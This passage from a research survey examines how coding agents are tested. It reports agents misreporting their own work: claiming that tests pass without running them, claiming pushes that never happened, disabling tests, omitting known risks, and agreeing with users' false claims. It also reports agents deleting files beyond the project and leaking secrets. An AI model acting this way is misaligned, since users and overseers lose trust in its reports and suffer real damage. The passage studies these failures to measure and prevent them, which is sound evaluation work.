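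Among the reports of harm and attacks, 44% involved overwritten or altered files, 39% deletions and 17% leaked secrets. In 42%, the harm reached beyond the project folder. Where the outcome was known, 40% of the losses were permanent, 31% were easy to repair, and the rest took the user considerable effort. Some agents misunderstood the job, such as one that deleted files when the user had asked it to archive them. Others made small technical mistakes with large consequences. One tried to delete a file named "~", which is also shorthand for the user's home folder, and deleted the home folder instead.

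Every kind of limit failed in at least one report in this collection. In 56 reports, the agent didn't follow an explicit instruction. Sometimes it ignored the instruction, but in 28 cases the harness had dropped the instruction from the model's context when shortening a long conversation, which a better model would not solve. Failures of the harness's own protections contributed to 147 reports. In 80 of these, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the approval prompt didn't contain enough information for a sensible decision.

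Strict protections can also lead users to turn them off. One Cursor user switched off delete protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

These numbers don't measure how often such incidents happen, because nobody knows how many sessions the 290 reports came from, and people rarely report sessions in which nothing went wrong. Claude Code appears in 97 reports and Codex in 61, which may only mean that more people use Claude Code or that its users complain more publicly. The catalogue does show what can go wrong, and a tester can use it to choose which boundaries to build into an experiment.

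Zhong and colleagues designed a different kind of limit, YoloFS, which sits between the agent and the disk. The agent works as usual, but its changes stay in a holding area until the user accepts them, and the agent can inspect and undo the effects of each command. In eight of 11 tasks with hidden side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage. In the other three, the changes were still waiting for the user's decision. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99% of the time, as often as without YoloFS, and interrupted the user less. The developers ran these tests themselves. Undoing a change can't help once a password has leaked, so YoloFS asks the user before an agent reads sensitive files.

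## Does the agent report its own work accurately?

After a long job, many users read the agent's final report and never open the run log. The report can mislead them in three ways. Suppose an agent fixes a login bug but switches off one of the project's 40 tests because it keeps failing. If the agent reports that "all 40 tests pass", the statement is false. If it reports only that it fixed the bug, it leaves out the disabled test, which the user would want to know about. If it reports that it "adjusted the tests", the description is too vague for the user to act on.

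Testers need a different method for each kind of failure. To find false statements, they check each claim in the report against the record. To find omissions, they check whether the contents of the record appear in the report. To find thin mentions, they check whether someone with only the report can answer a question about the event.

### Claims without evidence

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared agents' final messages with their logs in 5,851 sessions from SWE-chat, a public collection of sessions that developers recorded while working on their own projects. About 83% of the sessions used Claude Code. In one session, the agent reported "All tests pass", but its log contained only commands that read or searched files. In another, the agent said it had pushed its changes to the project's shared repository, but its log contained no push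 command.

The claim about the push is almost certainly false, but the tests in the first session may well pass. The log shows only that nobody ran them. A count of unsupported claims can therefore include true ones. Even a true claim about tests is a problem if it is unsupported, because the user takes it for a test result.

Unsupported claims are also hard to count automatically. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used simple rules to match claims with actions, and a language model for the claims that the rules couldn't place. They found no support for 35.3% of the claims this way. They then checked 99 of the model's verdicts by hand. The model had classified 66 of these claims as supported, but they found support for only 36, and their verdicts matched the model's little more often than chance. They rightly draw no conclusion from the 35.3%, though they suspect that the true figure is higher.

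When agents misreport their work, they seem mostly to overstate their success. *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build and improve other agents, found nine final reports that the record didn't support, and in all nine the agent claimed that the work was complete. None of the 21 reports in which the agent admitted partial completion or failure contradicted the record. An admission of failure therefore deserves more trust than a claim of success, although finding no contradictions in 21 reports is still compatible with an error rate of up to 13%.

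In four of the nine unsupported reports, the agent said that its new code worked, or that it had verified the code, when the final version had never run. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, vouched for a program that differed from every version it had run. An agent can easily make this mistake by testing its code, editing it again and then reporting the earlier test.

In such cases the agent did act, but it reported a broader result than its action established. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that reported "All clean" based on a line of output showing only that a check had finished, not that it had found no errors. Codex CLI's 11 completion claims in Dhuri's experiment are similar, since they rested only on the agent's own tests.

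### What developers complain about

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for the problem in developers' replies. They collected 20,574 sessions and used GPT-5.4 to find places where a developer objected to the agent's work or corrected it. A second pass removed almost half of these because the conversation didn't support them, leaving 16,118 episodes. Two human reviewers checked 200 of these and judged 93% genuine.

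The agent misreported its own work in 22.6% of the episodes. Typically it said a feature worked, and the developer replied that it still failed. In over a quarter of these cases, the agent also reported meeting a condition the developer had set when it hadn't.

The 22.6% is a share of complaints, so we can't infer from it what share of reports are wrong. Tang and colleagues miss false reports that developers believed, as well as any that developers noticed and fixed without complaining.

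Misreporting made up a growing share of complaints between February 2025 and April 2026, while complaints per message fell. Over the same period, command-line sessions became more common, and misreporting made up a higher share of complaints in them (26.7%) than in code editors (20.4%). The rise was not statistically significant within either group, so it may not mean that agents' code improved faster than their reports. The study isn't independent of Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's, because 5,785 of its sessions come from the same SWE-chat collection.

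### The coding atlas

*Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (Parikh, 2026) describes the coding atlas, a set of small controlled tests in which, unlike in a real session, the tester knows in advance what an honest report would contain. Each test gives the agent a small repository and a one-line instruction. The agent can do the job correctly or take a shortcut that only makes the work look finished, and a hidden check shows which it did.

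The tests check whether an agent reports that a job is only partly done. They also check whether it finds out which is wrong when the code and a test disagree, and whether it tells the user when the project's documentation contradicts something the user insists on.

After each run, Parikh has a record of what the agent changed on disk and a copy of what it told the user. A scoring program compares them using counts and fixed lists of phrases, so no language model has to judge the answer. Anyone can repeat the scoring and get the same result. However, an agent that disclosed a problem in unexpected words could be scored as silent.

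Parikh tested 14 configurations: Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI, and eleven models in the OpenCode harness. Each ran six scenarios three times, with no permission prompts. In their 12 runs on the work scenarios, most configurations never took the shortcut and reported the job as done, while Codex CLI and Gemini CLI did so twice.

The agents differed much more when the user was wrong. Parikh checked six replies from each configuration and counted how many went along with the user's false claim without mentioning that the documentation contradicted it. Claude Code never did this, nor did OpenCode with Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 or Kimi K3. Codex did it all six times, as did OpenCode with Gemini 3.5 Flash. Everything in such a reply may be accurate, but the omission leaves the user believing the false claim.

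In Gemini CLI, the same Gemini model stayed silent in only three of six replies. Parikh concludes that the harness is partly responsible for the behaviour. This is plausible, because the two harnesses send different instructions, but six replies from each are too few to establish it. If the harness made no difference, chance would produce a split this uneven about 18% of the time. The perfect scores are also weak evidence, since six good replies out of six are compatible with a silence rate of up to 39%.

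Parikh also compared each final message with the commands the agent ran. He counted runs in which the agent claimed that tests passed without running any, ran a destructive command without mentioning it, or edited files and then reported almost nothing. Gemini CLI did at least one of these in five of its 18 runs and Claude Code in two, while most configurations never did.

Parikh's usage-billed runs cost about two dollars per configuration at September 2026 prices. Ten times as many runs of one configuration would cost about 20 dollars and produce 60 replies to false claims instead of six. Two such batches would probably settle whether the harness matters for Gemini 3.5 Flash. A tester should also reword the scenarios, because each construct has only one wording and the public tests could end up in the training data of later models.

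### Measuring what the reports leave out

Some studies count false statements and omissions together. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) gave agents tasks that required reading certain files, and in 67.9% of runs the agents left at least one of those files entirely unread. Depending on the model, the report was misleading in 59% to 96% of these incomplete runs, because it either claimed a complete review or didn't disclose the gap. The user is equally misinformed either way, but the combined figure doesn't show how often the agent made a false claim.

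Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, measure omissions separately with a method called CTXGAP. They gave agents real bug reports from SWE-bench Verified, each with the same four instructions: investigate without changing code, implement a fix, run the tests and report the result, and assess the remaining risk. After each step, they saved everything so far, including the agent's reasoning, commands and outputs.

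A language model then read the saved record and listed facts, such as a failed command or a rejected option, with the evidence for each. It rated every fact from 1 (trivial) to 3 (its absence could change the user's instructions or judgement), and Xu and colleagues discarded the facts rated 1. The model then wrote a question and a reference answer for each fact in a sample of the rest.

A fresh copy of the model, the "reader", answered each question three times from the agent's reports alone and three times from the full record, with the user's instructions available both times. Another copy graded the answers against the reference, giving half credit for partial answers. If the model had found N facts in a category at a checkpoint and written questions about n of them, each question counted N/n times, so that heavily sampled categories didn't dominate. The gap is the score from the full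 record minus the score from the reports.

The main sample has 37 tasks and 4,799 questions. The table also includes results for some other views of the same runs.

| What the reader saw | Average length in characters | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Latest report only | 2,565 | 23.9% |
| All reports so far | 6,564 | 52.0% |
| Full terminal output | 25,477 | 73.6% |
| Full record without the model's reasoning | 107,388 | 89.0% |
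| Full record | 167,389 | 92.7% |

The gap between the reports and the full record is 40.7 points. The agents could have supplied most of the missing facts, because they scored 93.6% when Xu and colleagues asked them the questions directly. But a user has to know that something happened before asking about it. Reading the terminal output closes about half of the gap, but it means reading almost four times as much text.

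The gap remained even when the agent succeeded. Hidden tests confirmed that the agent had fixed the bug in 30 of the 37 tasks. At the end of those tasks, after the user had explicitly asked about remaining risks, the reader scored 57.1% from the reports and 91.9% from the full record, a gap of 34.8 points.

In one case, the agent changed Django, a Python framework for building websites, so that it called a new method that some sites' own user-account code might lack. On such a site, someone who changed their password and then opened the site on another device could get a server error (HTTP 500) instead of being logged out as usual. Someone deciding whether to release the change would want to know this. The agent had worked it out during its analysis, but its reports did not convey the condition, even after it was asked to assess risk. When asked why the risk was wider than first thought,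 the reader failed all three times with the reports and succeeded all three times with the full record.

The score from the full record is high partly because every question concerns something in that record, and because Xu and colleagues dropped the 54 questions that the reader couldn't answer from it at all. Dropping them had little effect on the gap, but the 52.0% is more informative than the full-record score. Even the full record omits some of what the agent's scripts did.

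### Mentioned but not explained

In another Django run, the agent wrote two test scripts. One stood in for psql, a database program, and printed the settings it received. The other ran Django's database command with and without a password. In its report, the agent mentioned a test with a fake psql but didn't identify the two scripts or explain what each did, so the reader couldn't answer a question about them.

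Two people examined 195 facts that the reader had failed to recover from the reports. One estimated that facts mentioned without enough detail account for 55% of the gap and facts never mentioned for 42%; the other estimated 59% and 34%. The margins of error are too wide to establish that facts mentioned without enough detail make up more than half. An automatic classifier had attributed 71% of the gap to facts that the reports did "not convey", which could be misread as meaning that the agent never mentioned them.

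For 99 of the thinly mentioned facts, Xu and colleagues added either another brief, related mention or an excerpt of evidence from the record. The mention left the reader's score unchanged, while the evidence raised it by 19 points. They could see the reference answer when they chose the evidence, so some excerpts nearly contained the answer. The advantage was still 14 points without the 11 excerpts that most closely matched the answer.

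A checklist that counts whether a report mentions tests, risks and failures could therefore give a useless report full marks.

### The sample and the questions

The 37 tasks are not a random sample. Xu and colleagues analysed the available batches from a set of 76, and these contained too many easy tasks. Only 11% of the 37 were in the hardest group, compared with 25% of the 76. When they later measured the rest, the gap across all 76 was 43.8 points, so the selection probably made the reports look slightly more accurate than they were. All the tasks are Python bug fixes, and results could differ for other kinds of work.

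It is more worrying that one model, HY4-preview, did nearly every step. It extracted the facts, wrote and answered the questions, and did much of the grading, so any odd preference it has could affect the whole result. Xu and colleagues repeated all these steps from scratch with a DeepSeek model on the same 37 runs, and the gap was 39.8 points, almost the same as before. Two people also graded the answers to 360 questions. Their grades gave a gap of 40.5 points, compared with 41.0 from the model's grades.

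These checks make it unlikely that the gap is specific to one model or caused by the grading. The gap also appeared in three harnesses on 12 shared tasks. It was 41 points in Claude Code, 39 in Pi and 49 in DeepSeek's DSH, but the differences between harnesses are not statistically significant.

Questions about details that no supervisor needs, such as an exact file path, explain only a small part of the gap, if two models' judgement of what is useful is sound. The models judged whether the facts behind 200 questions would help a supervisor, and the gap was 36 points among the questions that both considered useful. In a subset of 159 questions, the gap was 48 points where the answer depended on exact wording and 37 points where it didn't. No human assessed which facts were useful, which is the study's main weakness.

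Xu and colleagues used a model as the supervisor, so they did not test whether people would act differently with the missing facts. The model changed its next instruction in 72% of cases after receiving an omitted fact and in 53% after a reminder of a fact it could already have known, so any extra text often changed the instruction. When Xu and colleagues checked seven of the new instructions by hand, only one was clearly about the added fact.

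### Should a report be short?

In their best-known result, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that the agent's final message referred to only 9.4% of its actions. This low score isn't a fault in itself, because a report that repeated everything in the log would be useless. A model that tried to reconstruct the list of action types from the message scored 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The one-in-eleven figure mainly shows that final messages are short, because Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich counted at most one action per claim. The median session had 59 actions and the median report had four claims, so a session with those numbers could not score above 7%, however good its report was. They also compared only the last message with the log of the entire session, although earlier messages may have covered earlier work. In CTXGAP, the reader scored 23.9% from the latest report and 52.0% from all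 of the reports, so this choice matters a great deal.

They also found that when an agent departed from its stated plan, the sequence of actions in its report tended to resemble the plan more than the log. The correlation was 0.55, and the effect remained after they accounted for the lengths of the plan, report and log. The comparison is crude, because it sorts all actions into six types and most reports contain only a few claims. But it suggests that a user who knows the plan should be wary of a report that matches it too closely.

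CTXGAP directly tests whether the reports leave out information because they are short. Xu and colleagues had a model rewrite the reports from the full record at about the original length, once with ordinary instructions and once with a focus on the kinds of facts that reports often omit. Across 129 checkpoints, the reader scored 67.2% with the original reports, 75.5% with the ordinary rewrites and 75.7% with the targeted ones. Agents could therefore convey noticeably more in the same space, but focusing on commonly omitted facts had no detectable added benefit.

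The original reports scored much higher in this experiment than in the main study (52.0%), although most of the questions were the same. Too few questions were left out to explain the gap, so the answering or grading probably differed, and only scores from within the experiment can be safely compared. The rewriting model also had the advantage of looking back over the whole job, while the agent had written its reports one step at a time.

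About a quarter of the score was still missing after the rewrites, so better writing doesn't remove the need to choose what to include. Adding text helps if it contains the right things. When Xu and colleagues added an ordinary summary to the old reports, the score in the main sample rose only from 52.0% to 52.8%. Adding a summary with fixed headings instead raised it to 59.7%. On its own, the summary with fixed headings scored 45.2% at less than half the length of the reports, which would be a reasonable trade for a user in a hurry.

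Brevity excuses some omissions but not false statements, because an accurate claim can be as short as an inflated one. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* gives an example of a faithful report: "Standalone initialization with a mock client completed in 19 ms." This is hardly longer than a claim that the program works, and the user can tell from it that nobody has yet tried the program with a real client.

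## What changes when a framework coordinates several agents?

When several agents share a task, each works partly from text that another agent wrote. If one agent leaves something out, the next may never receive it. An orchestration framework passes this text between the agents, so its design can affect the result even when every agent runs the same model.

### What the framework controls

Suppose a user asks for a button that exports a customer list to a spreadsheet, without email addresses. A planner agent breaks the job into steps, a coder agent writes the program, and a reviewer agent checks it. The developer can configure the framework to run the agents in a fixed order or to have a model pick the next agent after every turn.

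The framework also controls what each agent sees. If the planner's steps don't mention email addresses and the coder receives only those steps, the coder will probably export every column. The reviewer can catch this if it has the user's original request, but not if it has only the plan and the code. The framework can pass on the state of the job (its files, results and decisions so far) as the full conversation, a summary, or a record with fixed fields. The full conversation keeps every detail, but it uses more tokens with every turn, while a summary may omit the rule about email addresses.

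The framework also has rules for retrying and stopping. If the coder's test command times out, the framework may run it again, show the coder the error, or end the job. If the reviewer keeps rejecting the code, a limit on turns or spending has to end the exchange.

Four widely used frameworks handle the order of work differently, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). In LangGraph, the developer lays out the steps as a graph with conditions on the connections. CrewAI organises agents into teams with roles. Microsoft's AutoGen runs a group conversation, and in OpenAI's Agents SDK one agent hands control to another. These styles overlap, since a comparison of the frameworks' documented features in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) lists handoffs for LangGraph and AutoGen too. AutoGen is becoming a new product, Microsoft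 Agent Framework, according to *AgentOpt v0.1 Technical Report* (2026), so test results for AutoGen may not apply to its successor.

There seems to be no published test of whether these four frameworks behave as documented. Such a test would not be hard to design. For a handoff, a tester could check that the first agent takes no further action after transferring control and that the second agent receives the messages specified in the documentation.

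### How a requirement gets lost

If each of five hand-offs keeps a requirement with probability 0.95, and the hand-offs are independent, the requirement survives all five with probability

0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77.

A framework that loses 5% of requirements at each step would therefore lose almost a quarter of them by the end.

Real errors are not independent, partly because some requirements are easier to lose than others. Suppose half of the requirements always survive, while the other half survive each hand-off 90% of the time. On average, 95% still survive the first hand-off, and about 80% survive all five, slightly more than the simple calculation gives.

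Dependence between agents' errors does more damage when a team relies on a second check. If two reviewers each miss 10% of faults and their errors are independent, they would both miss the same fault only 1% of the time. If both receive the same incomplete message, they could both miss the fault almost every time. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes two such cases from a forecasting experiment. In one, the later agents in a chain committed to a confident probability without checking whether the earlier evidence had any substance. In the other, criticism from other agents suppressed a correct minority view.

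### A taxonomy of team failures

Much of the later research classifies failures with MAST, a scheme introduced in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025). Six experts read 150 run logs, averaging over 15,000 lines each, from five frameworks and noted what went wrong without a list prepared in advance. They identified 14 types of failure.

Three annotators then labelled logs separately, five at a time, and revised the definitions after each round. Their agreement over 15 logs in the final rounds averaged 0.88 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Cemri and colleagues then had OpenAI's o1 model label all 1,642 logs from seven frameworks. Its agreement with the experts was 0.77.

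The failures fall into three groups:

| Group | Share of failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | An agent repeats a step or doesn't know when to stop |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | An agent withholds information that another needs |
| Task verification | 23.5% | An agent ends the job early or checks it badly |

In one log, a supervisor agent told a phone agent to log in with an email address. The phone agent had read in the app's documentation that it needed a phone number, but it reported only that the login had failed. The supervisor didn't ask why, and the two kept trying until the task failed.

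The agreement score of 0.88 is good evidence that trained people can apply the definitions consistently, though 15 logs is a small sample. A further round on two frameworks not used to create the scheme gave 0.79. The percentages are much less reliable because they describe the particular mix of frameworks, tasks and models that Cemri and colleagues collected, mostly with GPT-4o and other models that were old by 2026. A second diagram in the same paper shows different shares, and *Maat* (2026) leaves out the frequencies of individual failure types because they changed between revisions. Automatic labelling adds uncertainty too, as *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, found that several judge models could disagree about why the same run had failed.

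The seven frameworks include AG2, an offshoot of AutoGen, but not LangGraph, CrewAI or the OpenAI Agents SDK. The list of failure types may also not suit every design. Three of the types, including loss of the conversation history, don't arise when each agent keeps its own private context, according to *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026).

### Same model, different framework

To measure what the framework itself contributes, a tester keeps the model, tasks, prompts and budget fixed, changes only the framework, and records every hand-off. Rasheed, Sami and colleagues (2026) came close to this in *Agentic Frameworks for Reasoning Tasks*. They set up the same two GPT-5.2 agents, a solver and a verifier, in each of 22 frameworks. The tasks were general reasoning puzzles (BBH), school maths problems (GSM8K) and multiple-choice science questions (ARC), so the results provide little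 evidence about coding.

| Framework | BBH | GSM8K | ARC | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK | 91.1% | 44.3% | 92.5% | 75.9% |
| LangGraph | 89.8% | 44.4% | 89.6% | 74.6% |
| CrewAI | 78.9% | 42.8% | 91.5% | 71.1% |
| AutoGen | 24.1% | 4.6% | 90.9% | 39.9% |

Thirteen of the 22 frameworks had means between 74.6% and 75.9%, although the count in the paper's text is twelve. Most of the large differences came from runs that went out of control. AutoGen's agents exchanged so many messages that they used up the researchers' OpenAI quota and the run stopped, so its low scores mainly reflect unfinished work. Camel ran for 11 days on BBH without finishing because it repeatedly exceeded the model's context limit and then shortened the context. Upsonic cost $1,434 in one day because, when it couldn't extract an answer in the expected format, it called the model again with a longer prompt.

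These are serious faults, but some could depend on the set-up. For example, a different stopping rule might have kept AutoGen within its quota.

The GSM8K scores also look wrong. Nearly every framework that worked properly scored about 44% on these school math problems, yet Rasheed and colleagues cite a score of 40.3% for GPT-5.2 on FrontierMath, a far harder set. They attribute the GSM8K scores to the model's weakness in multi-step arithmetic, but scores this similar seem more likely to come from a shared fault, perhaps in how the scoring program read the answers. Testing GPT-5.2 on the same problems without a framework would help settle this.

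The token counts have a similar problem. The paper reports 83,196 output tokens for 685,443 requests, or about one token for every eight requests. It also reports 4.78 million tokens for Upsonic's expensive day, which is $300 per million. The whole experiment cost about 29 cents per million input tokens, so the Upsonic count is probably a thousand times too low. The dollar amounts are more believable because they fit the experiment's total number of input tokens.

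*Beyond Leaderboards* (Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues, 2026) examined what agents did as well as what they answered. It tested LangGraph, LlamaIndex, AutoGen and CrewAI with GPT-4o on the same 49 office tasks, such as keeping the issue tracker Jira in sync with other systems. A run had an "effect" if it changed something in those systems.

| Framework | Tokens per run | Runs with no effect | Runs with no effect that claimed success |
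|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 2,260 | 27 | 14 |
| LlamaIndex | 2,055 | 27 | 14 |
| AutoGen | 2,210 | 29 | 16 |
| CrewAI | 8,942 | 21 | 5 |

All 196 runs ended normally, with a final answer and no failed tool calls, so all four frameworks would have received a perfect score if judged only on completion. CrewAI did the most work and made the fewest empty claims, but it used about four times as many tokens, mostly because its prompts were longer.

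Grynets and colleagues ran each combination once and had not yet checked whether the changes were correct, so more activity may not mean better results. They used a simple rule to identify the empty claims, which may have overcounted them. The runs averaged only two or three model calls each, leaving little room for coordination, so the experiment compares the frameworks mainly as harnesses for one agent.

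Other comparisons differ widely on how much frameworks matter. In *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), scores for the same model varied by at most two or three points across LlamaIndex, LangChain and Vectara. In *ADK Arena* (2026), success on SWE-bench ranged from 0% to 80% across 51 frameworks. But a language model wrote the agents for that test, and GPT-5.4 often produced an agent that called the model once and stopped, without using the framework's loop. The 80-point range therefore reflects the quality of the generated code as well as the frameworks. These findings are fairly consistent if frameworks that work properly score about the same on simple tasks, while faults in retrying, stopping or managing context can make a run fail.

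### Breaking a message on purpose

Ordinary runs may contain few faults, so a tester who wants to see how a team of agents handles them has to cause some, a method called fault injection. A small program between the agents, or between an agent and its tools, changes selected messages. The tool described in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) can delay, drop or truncate messages, and its rules can specify the sender and the recipient. In the export example, a tester could remove the line about email addresses from the planner's message and see whether the coder asks about it, the reviewer notices, or the finished button exports the addresses.

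The tester should also run the tasks with the interceptor in place but no faults injected, in case the interceptor itself changes the result. The injector in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) has a setting for this, which forwards everything unchanged.

Testers also need to confirm that each fault occurred. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) attached two kinds of fault to particular tools, and they occurred in only 71% and 74% of the trials. Counting the other trials as successful recoveries would make the agent look much more robust than it is. *SSCBench* (2026) points out that even when a fault occurs, the agent may not later come across information that contradicts it. An agent that ignores that information has done worse than one that never saw it, even if both give the same wrong answer.

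Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report the largest experiment on messages between agents in *When Messages Go Wrong*. They built three kinds of team in AutoGen and gave them 100 tasks in web browsing, software and office work. In the sequential team, a planner instructs a worker, whose results go to a verifier and then to an agent that makes the final decision. The flat team is the same, except that the worker also sends its results directly to the deciding agent. In the hierarchical team, a supervisor does everything except the worker's job.

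Zhou and colleagues injected 15,882 faults, most of them into the worker's message about its results. These faults dropped, delayed or altered the message, removed part of it, or replaced it with an old one. The task failed in 80.2% of these runs. The flat team still succeeded in 53.0% of its runs, compared with 3.3% for the sequential team and 3.2% for the hierarchical team.

The design of the experiment explains much of this gap. The flat team's second copy leaves the worker before the fault occurs, so the deciding agent always has an intact version. The other two teams have no second route. When the fault came before the worker's results split into two copies, the teams differed by less than one percentage point. In a smaller follow-up, resending lost messages and ignoring duplicates raised success from 0% to 100% for those two faults. The 3% figures therefore describe teams without such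 protection. They also don't measure how often messages get lost in practice, because the researchers caused every fault.

For some tasks, success also required the expected evidence to reach the end of the chain, so the 80.2% isn't the share of wrong answers either. One run that counted as a failure had a correct final answer but lacked three required fields of evidence.

Among 8,335 failures with full records, 20.7% were silent, meaning that the team carried on without any immediate sign of trouble. When part of the worker's message was missing, 76.2% of failures were silent, compared with none when the whole message was missing. A framework can easily detect that a message hasn't arrived, but an incomplete message is harder to tell from a complete one.

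Testers who record only the final result can miss the same problem. In the follow-up, the flat team completed every faulted task, but an agent had accepted incorrect evidence in 97.2% of those runs.

Sending more copies of the evidence helps only if at least one copy is intact. When Zhou and colleagues let the fault affect every route, including attempts to fetch the evidence again, all 36 runs failed, even with their protections switched on.

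### Would a stronger model solve this?

These faults may be temporary, because a more capable model could detect the gap and request clarification. Grynets and colleagues found some support for this when they kept LlamaIndex and changed the model. Among runs that had no effect, GPT-4o claimed success in 14 of 27, GPT-5.5 in 2 of 28, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none of 13. The average number of changes per run also varied more between models (0.5 to 1.8) than between frameworks (0.4 to 0.7). The apparent fault in three frameworks therefore came largely from GPT-4o, an old model by 2026.

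Zhou and colleagues, by contrast, found that changing the model rescued between 0.2% and 4.5% of failed runs, while switching to the flat team rescued 19.3% to 27.0%. But their three models were DeepSeek V4 Flash and two Qwen models with 9 and 27 billion parameters, none of them at the frontier. Many of the faults also removed information that the agents could not recover, so changing the model could not have helped in those cases.

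Whether a better model helps probably depends on whether the framework gives it a chance to recover. In one set of tasks, an agent could look up a table again after the first copy had gone missing. In 110 of these runs with DeepSeek, the agent got the table again in 82 and succeeded in 74 of those. The other 28 runs all failed. A stronger model might request the table again more often, but only if the framework allows it.

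Developers can also fix some faults without changing the model. In ChatDev, a framework that imitates a software company, one agent sometimes ended the discussion before the "CEO" agent had agreed. Cemri and colleagues gave the CEO the final word, and the success rate rose by 9.4%.

### One model family in two harnesses

*AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues, 2026) tested three Claude models in two harnesses, the software that surrounds a model: Claude Code and the Explyt AI Agent. If better models made the harness irrelevant, the gap between the two should shrink as the model improves. Most of the researchers work for Explyt, which makes the latter, so they had an interest in the result.

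The benchmark has 16 Java programming scenarios based on developers' accounts of recent work and on summaries of real sessions. A language model plays the user twice in each scenario, once neutrally and once in a bad mood, which makes 32 runs per agent. Automatic checks test the result, for example by checking whether the project's tests pass. GPT-5.4 then reads the whole run and scores the outcome, how well the agent followed instructions, avoidable mistakes, pleasantness and use of tools. The quality index is the average of these five scores and the pass rate on the automatic checks.

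| Model | Quality index, Explyt | Quality index, Claude Code | Checks passed, Explyt | Checks passed, Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 81.5 | 76.2 | 26 of 32 | 26 of 32 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2 | 70.1 | 26 of 32 | 29 of 32 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 58.2 | 63.6 | 24 of 32 | 27 of 32 |

Claude Code led Explyt by about five points with Haiku, the weakest of the three models, but trailed it by about five with Opus, the strongest. One reason may be how well each framework's file-editing tool worked with each model. Explyt's edits succeeded 66% of the time with Haiku and 100% with Opus, while Claude Code's succeeded 93% and 92% of the time. Podivilov and colleagues suggest that Haiku may have had more exposure to Claude Code during training, but they can't check this.

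Explyt's lead with Opus may not be due to its harness alone, because Claude Code ran Opus at a different reasoning setting. The two agents also passed the same number of automatic checks with Opus, and over 40% of the gap in the quality index comes from pleasantness, the most subjective score. Claude Code did as well as Explyt or better on the automatic checks with all three models, though a difference of three runs out of 32 could easily be chance. When Podivilov and colleagues ran another model five times, 16 of the 32 runs passed on some attempts and failed on others. The quality index was steadier, with a standard deviation of 0.9 points, so a five-point gap is probably more than noise on these scenarios, though it could differ on other tasks.

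The logs also revealed software faults that someone looking only at the scores would have blamed on the model. Kimi K2.6 came last with an index of 28.1. In 20 of the 21 reviews of its tool use, the judge found badly formed requests, which Podivilov and colleagues trace to a parsing fault at OpenRouter, the service that relayed the model's replies. In a nightly test of Explyt, two simultaneous tool calls crashed the harness. The final answer showed little sign of the crash, but the developers found the cause because the benchmark had kept the full log and the reason the run ended.

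## How can a tester tell that a product has changed?

The parsing fault at OpenRouter lowered Kimi K2.6's scores only while it lasted. Every test result likewise describes an agent on the day of the test, and the vendor can change the agent the next day without changing its name. The vendor might replace the model, rewrite the system prompt, lower the default effort (how much reasoning the model does before it acts) or alter the software that runs the model on its servers.

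Changes to the program on the user's machine usually come with a new version number, but changes on the server don't. According to an incident notice quoted by Willison, Anthropic rolled out new server software on 25 August 2025, and some requests to Claude Opus 4.1 got worse answers for the next 56.5 hours. Anyone who benchmarked Claude Code with that model on 26 August could have mistaken the server fault for a weakness in the model.

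### The logs behind issue #42796

On 2 April 2026, Stella Laurenzo, a director at the chip maker AMD, filed a public bug report on Claude Code's GitHub page, according to *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse*. The report, issue #42796, was titled *Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with the Feb updates*. Its evidence came from 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls and 17,871 blocks of "thinking", the reasoning the model writes before it acts.

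InfoQ (2026) credits this analysis to Laurenzo, while *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026) credits the data work to Ben Vanik. The logs seem to be Vanik's own. He published the full text in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* under his username, benvanik (2026), and explains there that Claude wrote it from his data.

The main measure is the number of file reads per file edit. A tester can compute it from Claude Code's session logs, which have one record per line and include the tool's name in the record of each tool call. In early February, about 465 of every 1,000 tool calls were reads and 71 were edits, or 6.6 reads per edit. By mid-March, there were 310 reads and 154 edits per 1,000 calls, or 2.0 reads per edit.

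| | 30 Jan – 12 Feb | 13 Feb – 7 Mar | 8 – 23 Mar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads, share of tool calls | 46.5% | 37.7% | 31.0% |
| Edits, share of tool calls | 7.1% | 13.2% | 15.4% |
| Reads per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to a file the agent had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

The share of reads fell by a third while the share of edits more than doubled, so Vanik's text overstates the change when it describes a model that stopped reading code before changing it. The fourth row is better evidence of careless editing because it measures whether the agent had read the file it was about to change.

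The length of the thinking was harder to measure, because Claude Code began leaving the text of the thinking out of its logs in early March and left out all of it from 12 March. Each block still came with a signature, which is a string of characters. In the 7,146 blocks that had both, the length of the signature and the length of the thinking had a correlation of 0.971, so Vanik used the signatures to estimate the missing lengths. The median fell from about 2,200 characters in early February to 720 in late February and 600 after 12 March. The last figure is reliable only if the two lengths were still related in the same way once Anthropic hid the text.

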